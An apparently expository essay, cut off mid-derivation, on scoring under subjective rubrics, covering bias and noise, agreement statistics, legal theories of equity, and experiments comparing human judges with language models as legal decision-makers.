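# Human and automated judgement under subjective criteria

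## Rubrics, evaluators and how their scores are compared

Judgement under subjective criteria means scoring work, people or cases against written standards that competent evaluators can interpret differently. Prize juries, examiners, grant panels and hiring committees do this, as do courts in some of their decisions. Computer programs now do a good deal of it too, such as marking school essays, and language models grade the output of other language models. Written criteria usually capture only part of what the scoring is meant to assess. An evaluator who departs from them may be making up for a gap in the criteria or may simply be wrong, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which.

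A rubric is a written set of criteria, usually with levels or points, that evaluators use to score work or cases. A rubric's aim is what the scoring is supposed to find or reward. A subjective criterion, such as originality or fairness, has no answer key, and competent evaluators can disagree on it. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes two common layouts in university marking. In one, the marker places the work on a numbered scale for each criterion, multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The other is a grid of criteria against levels, with a short description in every cell, and the marker picks the cell that fits best.

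### An essay prize

Suppose a local history society offers a prize for the best essay on why the town's population fell after the railway came. Nine judges score each entry from 0 to 10 on clarity, originality, evidence and whether it "answers the question". One entrant uses the parish registers to show that the population never fell and that the apparent decline came from a change in the census boundary. This is the best entry, but a typical judge gives it 8, 9, 9 and 2, an average of 7. A rival submits a tidy, well-footnoted explanation of the supposed decline, which scores 8, 7, 8 and 9, an average of 8, and wins the prize.

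A similar case arose in Copenhagen in 1840, but there the judges went beyond the text of their question instead of sticking to it. The Danish Royal Society of Sciences had asked whether the basis of morals lies in an idea of morality found directly in consciousness or in some other source of knowledge. Schopenhauer sent the only entry, and the Society refused him the prize. In its judgment, reprinted in the 1903 English edition of Schopenhauer's *The Basis of Morality*, the Society complained that he had omitted "the essential part of the question", the connection between metaphysics and ethics, which he had put in an appendix. The translator, Arthur Bullock, replied that the question never mentions that connection. The Society also found the argument unproven and objected to rude remarks about eminent recent philosophers (Hegel and Fichte, according to Bullock), so we can't tell how much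 the unwritten requirement contributed to the refusal.

### How a rubric falls short

Scores can vary with something other than the quality a test is meant to measure. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, calls this construct-irrelevant variance, and it can lower or raise scores. Poor readers who know their history lose marks on a history test written in difficult prose, while anyone who has practised a famous tune gains marks on a sight-reading test that uses it. In the essay prize, the "clarity" criterion could easily end up rewarding a polished style.

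A rubric can also leave out something that deserves reward, which Messick calls construct underrepresentation. For essays this is close to unavoidable. Sadler notes that published marking lists commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while a collection he assembled from such lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Some qualities are also hard to put into words. The history society's rubric has no criterion for correcting the record, so the entrant's main achievement can earn points only indirectly, under "originality" or "evidence". Messick thinks every assessment has both faults. Longer lists may not solve the problem, because each added criterion is another chance to reward something irrelevant.

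Sadler calls the choice of criteria and weights arbitrary in the sense of discretionary. People choose with care, but without an accepted principle or evidence to guide them. In the essay prize, every line has weight 1, with no reason given in the sheet, and changing one weight can change the winner. If the fourth line has weight *w* and the others weight 1, the dissenting essay gets 26 + 2*w* points and its rival gets 23 + 9*w*, so the dissenting essay wins only when *w* is below three sevenths.

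Adding scores is a choice, and it lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. Sadler contrasts this with a conjunctive rule, which requires a work to reach a threshold on every criterion, and a disjunctive rule, which requires a high enough level on only one. Requiring at least 5 on every criterion would exclude the dissenting essay, whereas giving the top grade to any entry with a 9 for originality would win it the prize. Sums also ignore interactions between criteria. A 2 for "answers the question" means that the entrant wandered off the subject if the evidence also scored 2, but it may mean that the entrant refuted the question's premise if the evidence scored 9. The low score reduces the total by the same amount in both cases.

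Finally, a rubric can fail on a case its writers did not foresee. The criterion "Answers the question" works for entries that accept the question, but not for one that shows the question to be mistaken. Sadler describes markers who discover, only on reading a particular work, a criterion that is missing from the list but crucial to their judgement. They cannot use it openly, because publishing a fixed list amounts to a promise that nothing else will count. Lawyers and philosophers have long disputed whether an evaluator may break such a promise to serve the rubric's aim.

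A set of criteria passes Sadler's test if nobody can find or invent an outstanding work that fails to excel on every criterion, or a mediocre one that is strong on all of them. It is hard to imagine an essay rubric that passes. He exempts some technical tasks where the criteria may cover everything that quality means, such as designing a solution method that assessors will test for correctness, efficiency and robustness. His evidence that criterion scores and overall quality don't always match in other tasks comes from conversations with academics. These establish that the mismatch happens, and he says that experienced assessors often notice it, but he doesn't measure how often it occurs.

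### Who or what does the scoring

A human rater reads the work, connects it with what they already know and picks a level, which is roughly how Zhang (2013), in *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays*, describes trained essay raters. The other three kinds of scorer are automated, so no person decides the individual case. A fixed formula computes a score from recorded facts using a rule written beforehand, as when an admissions office adds school grades to a test result. A model trained on human scores uses measurable features of a text to predict the mark human raters would have given, and Zhang warns that it can inherit their biases along with their standards. An LLM judge is a large language model that receives the work and a rubric and returns a score. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the growing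 use of LLM judges in place of human raters to evaluate other AI systems.

### Bias and noise

The errors of all these evaluators split in the same way. Let *T* be the score that the aim warrants, *X* the score that an evaluator actually gives, and *μ* the average of *X* over evaluators and occasions. The error *X* − *T* is the sum of *X* − *μ* and *μ* − *T*. Square that sum and average it, and the cross term vanishes, because *X* − *μ* averages zero. What remains is

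$$E[(X-T)^2] = (\mu-T)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X).$$

The left side is the mean squared error. The right side contains the squared bias and the variance due to noise. Bias is error that leans in one direction, and noise is unwanted variation between scores for the same work.

Suppose the dissenting essay deserves a 9 and the nine judges give it 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. Their average is 7, so the bias is −2 and its square is 4. The squared distances from 7 add up to 12, so the variance is 12/9, or 1.33. The squared bias and the variance add up to 5.33. The squared errors measured directly against 9 add up to 48, and 48/9 is also 5.33.

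Averaging the panel reduces only the noise term. With *n* independent judges, the noise variance of the average falls to Var(*X*)/*n*, here about 0.15, while the squared bias remains 4. The expected squared error of the panel's average is therefore still about 4.15, mostly because of a line on the sheet that all nine judges share. A formula that applies the sheet literally and returns 7 every time has a squared error of exactly 4, which is lower than the expected error of a randomly chosen judge. But a judge who ignores the fourth line, and whose scores scatter around 9 with a variance of 3, has an expected squared error of only 3. By this arithmetic, departing from a rubric improves accuracy when the squared bias it removes is larger than the noise variance it adds.

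Automated scorers can be noisy. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes an experiment in which LLM judges rated each response ten times, at a setting that lets the output vary between runs. At least 20% of the ratings differed from the judge's most frequent score for that response.

Noise is also easier to estimate than bias, because we can have several evaluators score the same work and measure the spread of their scores, while estimating bias requires knowing *T*.

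### Measuring agreement

Since *T* is usually missing, people who check scoring schemes tend to report agreement between evaluators. Raw agreement is the share of works that get the same score from two evaluators, and it can be high by chance alone. Two judges who each reject 90% of entries at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each level, the formula is

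$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Suppose judges A and B sort 50 entries into three levels:

| | B: weak | B: fair | B: strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: weak | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| A: fair | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |
| A: strong | 0 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |

The two judges agree on 7 + 12 + 15 = 34 of the 50 entries, so the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, is 0.68. Each judge uses the three levels for 20%, 40% and 40% of entries, so the agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.36. Kappa is (0.68 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36) = 0.32/0.64, or 0.50.

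Plain kappa counts a disagreement between weak and strong the same as one between weak and fair. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so the penalty is 1 for ratings one level apart and 4 for ratings two levels apart. The table has 16 disagreements, all one level apart, for a total penalty of 16. By chance, we would expect 24 entries one level apart and 8 two levels apart, for a total penalty of 24 + 8 × 4 = 56. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 16/56, or 0.71.

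If the row and column totals and the 34 agreements stay the same, but six of the 16 disagreements pair a weak rating with a strong one, plain kappa is still 0.50. The penalty rises to 10 + 24 = 34, and weighted kappa drops to 0.39.

*Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2023) reports that testing programmes commonly accept an automated scorer when its weighted kappa or its correlation with human ratings reaches 0.70, on the reasoning that the scorer then accounts for about half the variance in scores. But a scorer can meet this threshold and still predict the average human rating poorly. The same researchers found a test item with a weighted kappa of 0.86 on which the automated score reduced squared error by only 25% compared with giving every response the overall mean.

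Markers can also agree on a total while disagreeing on every criterion. If one gives 9, 5, 5, 9 and another gives 5, 9, 9, 5, both average 7. Sadler points out that many combinations of marks add up to a middling total and few to an extreme one, so some of the agreement between markers comes from the adding itself. No version of kappa measures how far scores are from the aim, so nine judges who all gave the dissenting essay a 7 would agree perfectly even though each was two points off.

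### The missing answer key

The 9 in that example was an assumption. A marker can settle the length of an essay or the format of its references by counting or checking, but the only way to check a judgement of originality is to make another judgement. Sadler notes that marking formulas therefore have no independent benchmark to be tested against.

Guerdan and colleagues argue that more than one rating may be correct when a criterion is ambiguous or raters disagree on principle. Collecting more votes does not necessarily help, because the form of the question can decide the outcome. For example, judges might have to mark "answers the question" yes or no for the dissenting essay. A third of them think only "no" is defensible, and two thirds think either answer is. If those who accept both tick "yes" nine times in ten, the tally is 60% yes. If they tick it one time in ten, it is about 7%. The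 majority verdict flips even though the judges' opinions about the essay are identical in the two cases.

The researchers tested the consequences with five commercial language models that rated online comments for toxicity. The usual check measures an LLM judge's agreement with one aggregated human label per item. The judge that did best on this check performed 34% worse than the one the researchers selected after allowing for several acceptable ratings. The figure comes from one criterion and one dataset, so it will not carry over to essays. The mechanism should still apply to them, so some of the spread among the nine judges may be legitimate disagreement rather than noise.

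People who need a benchmark anyway use a substitute, such as a later outcome. The society could wait ten years and see which essay historians cite. A later outcome doesn't depend on the judges' opinions at the time, and when judges are asked to make a prediction, it may be nearly the same as what they were asked to predict. But it is a poor benchmark for a prize, because citations measure attention as well as quality, the award itself attracts attention, and a losing essay may never be published.

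Expert consensus is quicker, and it is the usual choice for automated scoring. Casabianca and colleagues define the "true score" of a response as the expected value of its human ratings. This helps separate a machine's errors from the noise of individual raters. For example, if the machine's mean squared error against single ratings is 2 and the raters' noise variance is 1.33, its mean squared error against the true score is 0.67. But the definition assumes that the raters have no shared bias. If the panel's average is used as the key, the dissenting essay's correct score is 7, and the only judge who gave it a 9 made the joint-largest error on the panel.

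The last possible standard is the text of the rubric, which makes the right score whatever the rubric yields when correctly applied. Sadler observes that marking by formula already works this way, since markers treat the result as definitive. Fairness is an argument for this standard, because the entrants wrote their essays under the published terms. Bullock's defence of Schopenhauer is essentially an appeal to the text against judges who had something else in mind. However, this standard leaves out the rubric's aim, so every good-faith departure from the text counts as an error, even if it leads to a much better choice of winner.

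## How people depart from a rubric in good faith

Aristotle thought that the written text could not be the only standard for legal decisions. He explains why in Book V, chapter 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, which is about *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity. Legislators have to write in general terms, he argues, but on some matters no general statement is right in every case. So they write for the usual case, knowing that the rule will sometimes be wrong. He attributes this to the subject matter, not to the law or its author. When an unusual case comes up, he thinks it should be decided as the legislator would have decided it if present.

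Aristotle compares equity to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the shape of the stone. His *Rhetoric* has a more practical example, in which a law punishes anyone who wounds with an iron implement, and a man wearing a ring hits somebody. He is guilty under the written law, but Aristotle thinks he has not really committed the wrong in question.

Judges may correct the rule only towards what its author would have wanted, which may differ from what they want themselves. The history society's committee presumably wanted good history, and a 2 for "answers the question" would have embarrassed it. But if a railway museum paid for the prize and wanted a pamphlet about trains, the committee might have known about the dissenting essay and kept the criterion anyway.

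### Vehicles in the park

The best-known modern version of the dispute concerns a rule against vehicles in a public park. H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, used it in "Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals" (1958). The rule plainly covers an ordinary car, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are less clear. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases. Judges can apply the word directly to cases in the core, but they have to decide cases in the penumbra by asking what the rule ought to cover, given its aims.

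In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traced the penumbra to two human limits. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly unsettled as a result. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but until a child arrives with an electric toy car, nobody has decided how much quiet to give up for the child's pleasure. This is a problem for Aristotle's test, because there may be no fact about what the legislator would have said.

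Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in "Positivism and Fidelity to Law" (1958). He imagined local patriots who wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet it is hard to say whether the ban applies. Fuller argued that the ordinary car seems easy only because every purpose we might attribute to the ban, such as quiet or pedestrian safety, would exclude it. If so, purpose matters in the core as well. He also imagined a rule that made it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man has fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is not yet asleep. Only the waiting passenger has broken the rule as written, although it was meant for people like the man with the pillow.

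Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), offered an account of such cases that doesn't depend on unclear words. Rule-makers pick a category because it usually goes along with something they care about. A restaurant owner bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy the customers. The ban covers too much, since it keeps out a well-behaved guide dog, and too little, since it lets in other nuisances. The guide dog and Fuller's truck are troubling cases because one is clearly a dog and the other is clearly a vehicle. Someone who drops a rule whenever it conflicts with its purpose is deciding by the purpose and using the rule as a rough guide. On Schauer's account, following a rule means giving its words some weight even when they produce a worse result in the case at hand, which can be worthwhile because it makes decisions more predictable.

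Schauer's account fits the essay prize better than Hart's does. The criterion "answers the question" is somewhat vague, but the best entry would still have scored low under a clearer one, such as "explains why the population fell".

Hart compares an ordinary game, which has a scoring rule and an official scorer, with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. An occasional wrong ruling doesn't turn the ordinary game into the other one, even if the ruling is final. But if the scorer kept ignoring the scoring rule and the players put up with it, they would be playing a different game. Similarly, a judge who departs from a rubric in good faith still has to be trying to apply it, or at least to serve its aim.

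### Four departures in the essay prize

The dissenting essay loses to its rival by 28 points to 32 on the published scoring sheet. A judge who thinks this result is wrong can change it in several ways, some of which change the sheet more than others.

Filling a gap means deciding something that the sheet leaves open. The clearest example is how to break a tie, which the judges have to do one way or another. Adding a fifth criterion for correcting the historical record is more doubtful, because publishing a list of criteria implies a promise to use only those. A judge who adds it should at least apply it to every entry. The dissenting essay then wins if it beats its rival by more than four points on the new criterion.

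Another judge might interpret a vague term by its purpose. If "answers the question" means explaining the fall in population, a 2 is fair. If the society asked the question to find out what happened to the town after the railway came, the dissenting essay has answered it better than any other. Any score above 6 on that line then wins it the prize, and the judge hasn't added anything to the rubric or removed anything from it. Fuller would say that this is how people read. But a flexible enough reading of the purpose can justify almost any score.

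Reweighting keeps all four scores and changes how much each one counts. Halving the weight of the fourth line would still leave the dissenting essay just behind, 27 to 27.5. Judges can also reweight covertly by inflating the scores they care about, which would be hard to spot on a sheet full of 8s and 9s. Here, inflation alone would not make the dissenting essay win, because full marks on the other three lines would only raise its total to 32, a tie.

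Overriding a clear term is the most drastic option. Suppose the rules set a limit of 5,000 words and the dissenting essay has 5,400 because the author included a table from the parish registers. No interpretation of the limit allows 5,400 words. A judge who accepts the essay anyway might argue, with Aristotle, that the committee would have made an exception for such a table, but entrants who cut their own tables to meet the limit would have a fair complaint. A judge who admits that the essay doesn't answer the question but still gives it the prize is also overriding the sheet.

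Eric Alston and William Lehr propose a similar classification for courts, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026). In cases of novelty, social or technological change produces facts that the law did not anticipate. In cases of imprecision, the facts are settled but the legal standard doesn't determine who is liable. In cases of incommensurability, the judge has to weigh things that have no common measure. These classes roughly match gaps, vague terms and disputed weights. They argue that judges in such cases have to engage with contested human values, which no algorithm can do for them. Their list doesn't include overriding a clear term, and their argument gives it less support, because the judge already has an answer but disagrees with it.

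### Signs of good faith

A judge who holds a grudge can use any of these methods, so we can't infer much about the motive from the method alone. One useful test is whether the judge can state the reason publicly, including to the losing entrants. "The essay shows that the question rests on a mistake" passes this test, but "I was at school with the author" doesn't. A second test is whether the judge would treat like cases alike. Someone who forgives this essay for rejecting the question has to forgive any other entry that rejects it with equally good evidence. A third is whether the judge would make the same decision regardless of who gained, which we can check by imagining that the two authors had swapped names. Aristotle made a similar point when he described the equitable person as one who takes less than their share even when the law is on their side.

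The Copenhagen judges of 1840 show how hard the tests can be to apply. They gave public reasons for refusing Schopenhauer the prize, but he was the only entrant, so nobody can check how they would have treated a similar essay by someone else. They also complained that he was rude to eminent philosophers, which makes it doubtful that they were indifferent to who gained.

A judge can pass all three tests and still be wrong. Suppose a judge sincerely believes that the best history always overturns received opinion, and openly rewards every entry that does so. That judge is acting in good faith and will choose some terrible essays. The tests also don't show whether overrides improve measured outcomes. The public-reason test is further limited because the reason a person gives may not be the one that moved them.

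### Judging features and judging violations

Some departures may be unintentional. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four simple codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for an apartment building and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. The researchers recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to look at 2,000 images or short texts for each code.

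One group saw only the list of features and marked which were present. The researchers then applied the rule, counting a violation whenever a participant marked at least one feature. Another group saw the rule, judged directly whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their verdict. Twenty people in each group judged every item. Logically, the two methods should give the same answer.

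People who judged the rule directly found fewer violations than the other group under all four codes. The average difference was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The difference varied much more between individual items. The two groups gave significantly different verdicts on 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, including 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

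Part of the gap could come from the if-then step. If each of three absent features has a 10% chance of being ticked by mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is 27%, and one is enough for a violation. But people who judged the rule were also less likely to report the feature itself, for 11 of the 12 features. That comparison is imperfect because they were ticking features as reasons for a verdict, though it made no significant difference whether the verdict came before or after the features. Telling the people who only identified features what the judgement was for, for example that the clothes were for an office or school, didn't help much either.

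Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt when their answer amounted to an accusation. A little decision theory shows how this could work. Let *p* be the probability that the item really has a prohibited feature, *C*ᶠ the cost of a false accusation and *C*ᵐ the cost of missing a violation. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*ᶠ, and letting the item pass has an expected cost of *pC*ᵐ, so accusing is better only when

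$$p > \frac{C^f}{C^f + C^m}.$$

If a false accusation and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold for calling something a violation is a probability of one half. If a false accusation is twice as bad, the threshold rises to two thirds, and an item with a 60% chance of breaking the rule gets through. People in the two groups could therefore see the same skirt the same way and still give different answers. The experiment didn't measure how participants weighed the two errors, so this remains a hypothesis, and their verdicts had no consequences for anyone.

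The researchers trained some image and text classifiers on people's feature lists and others on their direct verdicts, then tested them all against direct verdicts. The classifiers trained on feature lists were less accurate and found too many violations. The loss in accuracy was about as large as that from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. For the comments, switching a small model to direct verdicts raised its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model raised accuracy by 2.1%. A rubric that has judges score features and then calculates the verdict from those scores may be harsher than the people who wrote it would be if they looked at the case themselves. Their verdicts wouldn't necessarily be right, because direct judgement leaves room for favouritism as well as leniency.

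### A war crimes appeal

Experiments with real judges give a less flattering picture of how people act when they have room to depart from a rule. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a lightly modified appeal from an international tribunal. The briefs turned on one easily understood point of law. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent favoured the lower court's decision and whether the file described a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

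Precedent had no detectable effect on whether judges upheld the decision, but the rates at which they upheld it differed by 45% between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal arguments and policy, but didn't mention the defendant's characteristics.

The same researchers later gave the case to 91 students at elite American law schools. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), they report that the students did the opposite, following the precedent rather than their sympathies. The two groups also looked at the documents in different patterns and wrote different kinds of reasons for their decisions.

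About half of the 31 judges saw each defendant, so the difference between two rates has a margin of error of up to about 35 percentage points. The effect of the defendant is too large to dismiss as chance, though its true size may be well below 45 points. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect of precedent, particularly of a weak precedent, so it does not show that federal judges ignore the law.

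Still, it is hard to see equity in what the judges did. The defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, so favouring one defendant over the other fails the test of indifference to who gains. The judges' written reasons would pass the public-reason test, but they leave out the factor with the largest measured effect. The judges may not have noticed its influence. Anyone who read only their opinions would have thought they were following the law much as the students did.

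Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not. Changing the prompt did not make it decide more like a judge. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning a judge who decides by legal rules alone. Legal realists, by contrast, think that fairness, policy and other considerations also shape what judges decide. Posner and Saran point out that most people would not consider the students qualified to be judges, so deciding as they do may not be a strength.

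The judges' silence about the defendant suggests one reason for the model's behaviour. In a 2026 lecture, summarised in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models learn from the "official story" of law. Published opinions contain the reasons judges are willing to write down. If sympathy affects the outcome but never appears in the opinion, a model trained on opinions has little chance to learn its role. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly.

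### A car accident in the wrong state

The next experiment used a more ordinary dispute. In *Law Matters* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied to a car accident. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the case came to a court in Wyoming or South Dakota. According to a French trade article, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, while South Dakota has a looser standard that favours the state with the most significant relationship to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both parties lived. They also varied which party seemed more sympathetic, making eight versions of the case.

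Critics of open standards such as South Dakota's had feared that they leave judges free to act on their biases, as Spamann and Klerman explain in a summary of the study. In the experiment, Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions, or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did, and no evidence of a sympathy effect.

Posner and Saran repeated this experiment with newer models in *Silicon Formalism*. According to Computertrends' *AI jako soudce*, a Czech trade report, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both 50%.

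The Czech report quotes Posner and Saran as arguing that the judges' apparent weakness is a strength, because people can depart from strict rules that would lead to bad decisions. They are more cautious in passages of their paper quoted on Hacker News, an online forum. There they define an error as a departure from the law, but add that such departures may not be lawless when a standard gives judges some discretion. They also leave open whether the models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

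We can't tell from the judges' 52% score whether they were tempering the law with mercy. Each state's law is correct in half of the eight versions, so a judge who always picked the law that compensated the injured driver in full would score 50%, as would someone tossing a coin. GPT-4.1 also scored 50%, and it would be odd to attribute that to mercy. We need to know which way the judges departed from the law, and in which cases.

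If judges were softening the law for people who deserved it, we would expect sympathy to affect their decisions. The study found no sign that it did, so the experiment's best test of the wisdom reading gave it no support. This doesn't rule out sympathy, because with 61 judges in two groups, the study could have missed an effect of 20 percentage points. Discretion under the standard doesn't explain everything, because the French article reports that the judges also made errors under Wyoming's fixed rule. Posner himself said in his lecture that they sometimes got facts or law wrong.

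Early drafts of the study suggest that some judges may have departed from the law more purposefully. Klerman and Spamann's 2019 draft reports that judges were more likely to choose the law that fully compensated the plaintiff, and their 2021 draft adds that many did so even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. The published abstract doesn't mention this. A separate paper by Klerman, described in Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Bias in Choice of Law*, uses an experiment and a database of vehicle accident cases, and finds some evidence of pro-plaintiff bias in both state and federal courts.

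A judge could sincerely prefer full compensation, defend that preference in public by arguing that injured people should get back what they lost, and apply it to every plaintiff. In the Wyoming cases, the preference would still override a clear term, and always to the plaintiff's benefit. It did not decide every case, though. The French article reports that the judges followed the law unanimously in two of the eight versions, both in Wyoming, with the accident in Kansas in one and Nebraska in the other. Wyoming's rule selects opposite laws in those two cases, so in one of them all the judges must have accepted the cap. But each version had only seven or eight judges, so patterns within a single version could easily arise by chance.

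My reading of a mixture of ordinary mistakes and some pull towards compensation fits this evidence better than wisdom alone does.

Researchers could learn more by showing each judge the relevant rule afterwards. Judges who had departed from the rule on purpose would stand by their decisions, while those who had misread it would want to change them.

There are also reasons to be cautious about GPT-5's perfect score. In the South Dakota cases, the answer key depends on Klerman and Spamann's assumption about which result a flexible standard produces. The study had also been public for years, so GPT-5's training data may have included it, a concern one Hacker News commenter raised. Another objected that federal judges usually leave this kind of technical analysis to their clerks and are out of practice at it. Even so, the gap between 52% and 100% is large, and for a question with a settled legal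 answer it counts in the model's favour.

### Law or justice

The cases so far had a legal answer and some irrelevant facts. Equity concerns cases where the rule gives an answer but the circumstances give a good reason to hesitate. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied this conflict in six experiments using short written cases. They collected about 50,000 decisions, comparing GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

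People gave some weight to both law and justice, while the models mostly followed whichever one the prompt named and largely ignored the other. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models. Prompting the models to consider how sympathetic the parties were, or to predict what a judge would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than people.

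In the essay prize, a model with this habit would choose the rival if the organisers told it to apply the sheet, and the dissenting essay if they told it to pick the best history. It would have trouble if told to apply the sheet unless doing so would be absurd, which is the instruction most organisers actually want to give. The person who writes the prompt then decides how to balance the sheet's wording against its aim for every entry before seeing any of them, and Aristotle's point was that nobody can do this well in advance.

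The human results don't show that each person weighs both sides, let alone weighs them well. If 60% of the decisions in a group of ten follow the rule, all ten people may be weighing both sides, or six may always follow rules and four never do so. Distinguishing these possibilities would require repeated decisions by the same people. Katz and Zamir also found much less variability among the models than among people. They regard this as generally a virtue, though it has shortcomings.

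*AI and the Law*, Katz's research page at Bar-Ilan University, describes experiments on contracts with similar results. People sometimes waived their rights, or even shared a loss, when the other party faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared losses and treated strict enforcement as legally and morally correct. Whether that is a fault depends on the contract, since a small supplier in trouble would welcome leniency but a lender trying to price a loan might not.

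A model can apply rules formally and still be biased. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. The models were more consistent than human jurors and slower to convict, but showed the same kinds of psychological bias.

### Changing the wording

Language models look less like strict readers of rules when researchers reword the question. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes, each worded in nine ways. Each dispute depended on the ordinary meaning of a term, such as whether a policy for car accessories covered a damaged GPS device that had been in the car. Some wordings reversed the order of "yes" and "no", some used a negation, and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement about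 coverage.

Of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, only nine produced the same verdict in all nine wordings. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the models each gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes, so they can hardly have been responding to the facts. GPT-4 was more consistent than most, reaching the same verdict in at least eight of the nine wordings for 68 disputes, about half, but in all nine for only five.

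The test is severe, and people would probably have trouble too if asked whether they disagreed that John was not covered. Most of the models were small, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may well be more consistent, but their perfect scores on the accident case don't show this, because choosing between two stated legal doctrines is a different task from deciding what counts as an accessory.

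Judges have already started asking models such questions. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked several about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about an in-ground trampoline, although the answer didn't decide the case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) criticises handing the interpretation of legal texts to models. A student paper described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could pass for an ordinary reader. Evidence from more than 800,000 queries indicated that they do not interpret texts as people do.

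Sensitivity to wording can make a judge fail the test of like cases. Two policyholders with identical claims could get different verdicts because their insurers' clerks phrased the question differently, even if neither clerk meant to influence the result. A dishonest clerk could also easily get the desired answer by trying several phrasings and reporting only one.

Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, make a more basic objection, which better models would not remove. They argue that applying a legal term always involves a judgement about what the law should cover, and that someone still has to choose how to find its ordinary meaning. They are answering supporters who hope that a model's knowledge of ordinary language will reduce the role of judges' own choices. John Rizner, who works for a legal technology company, argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing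 a model is now an exercise of legal judgement. If the history society asked a model whether the dissenting essay "answers the question", its organisers would have to decide whether to tell it about the parish registers and the purpose of the prize or give it only the four lines of the sheet. Those decisions could easily determine the winner, and they might never appear on the score sheet.

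## When overriding a score improves the decision

An honest override can still make a decision worse. Whether it helps depends on how much the rubric misses, how well the evaluator can see what is missing, and how much the evaluator trusts that impression. The third factor gets the least attention, and a short calculation shows why it matters.

### How much weight an impression deserves

Let *T* again be the score the aim warrants and *R* the score the rubric gives. The difference *e* = *T* − *R* varies from one work to the next. Suppose *e* has mean zero, so the rubric is right on average, and variance *V*. If nobody overrides any scores, the mean squared error is *V*.

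An evaluator who reads the work forms an impression of what the rubric has missed. The impression equals *e* + *b* + *n*, where *b* is the evaluator's constant bias and *n* is noise with mean zero and variance *S*, unrelated to *e*. The evaluator then adds a fraction *w* of this impression to the rubric's score. The error of the new score is

$$R + w(e+b+n) - T = w(b+n) - (1-w)e.$$

Square this and average it. The cross terms vanish, because *e* and *n* average zero and are unrelated, which leaves

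$$(1-w)^2V + w^2(b^2+S).$$

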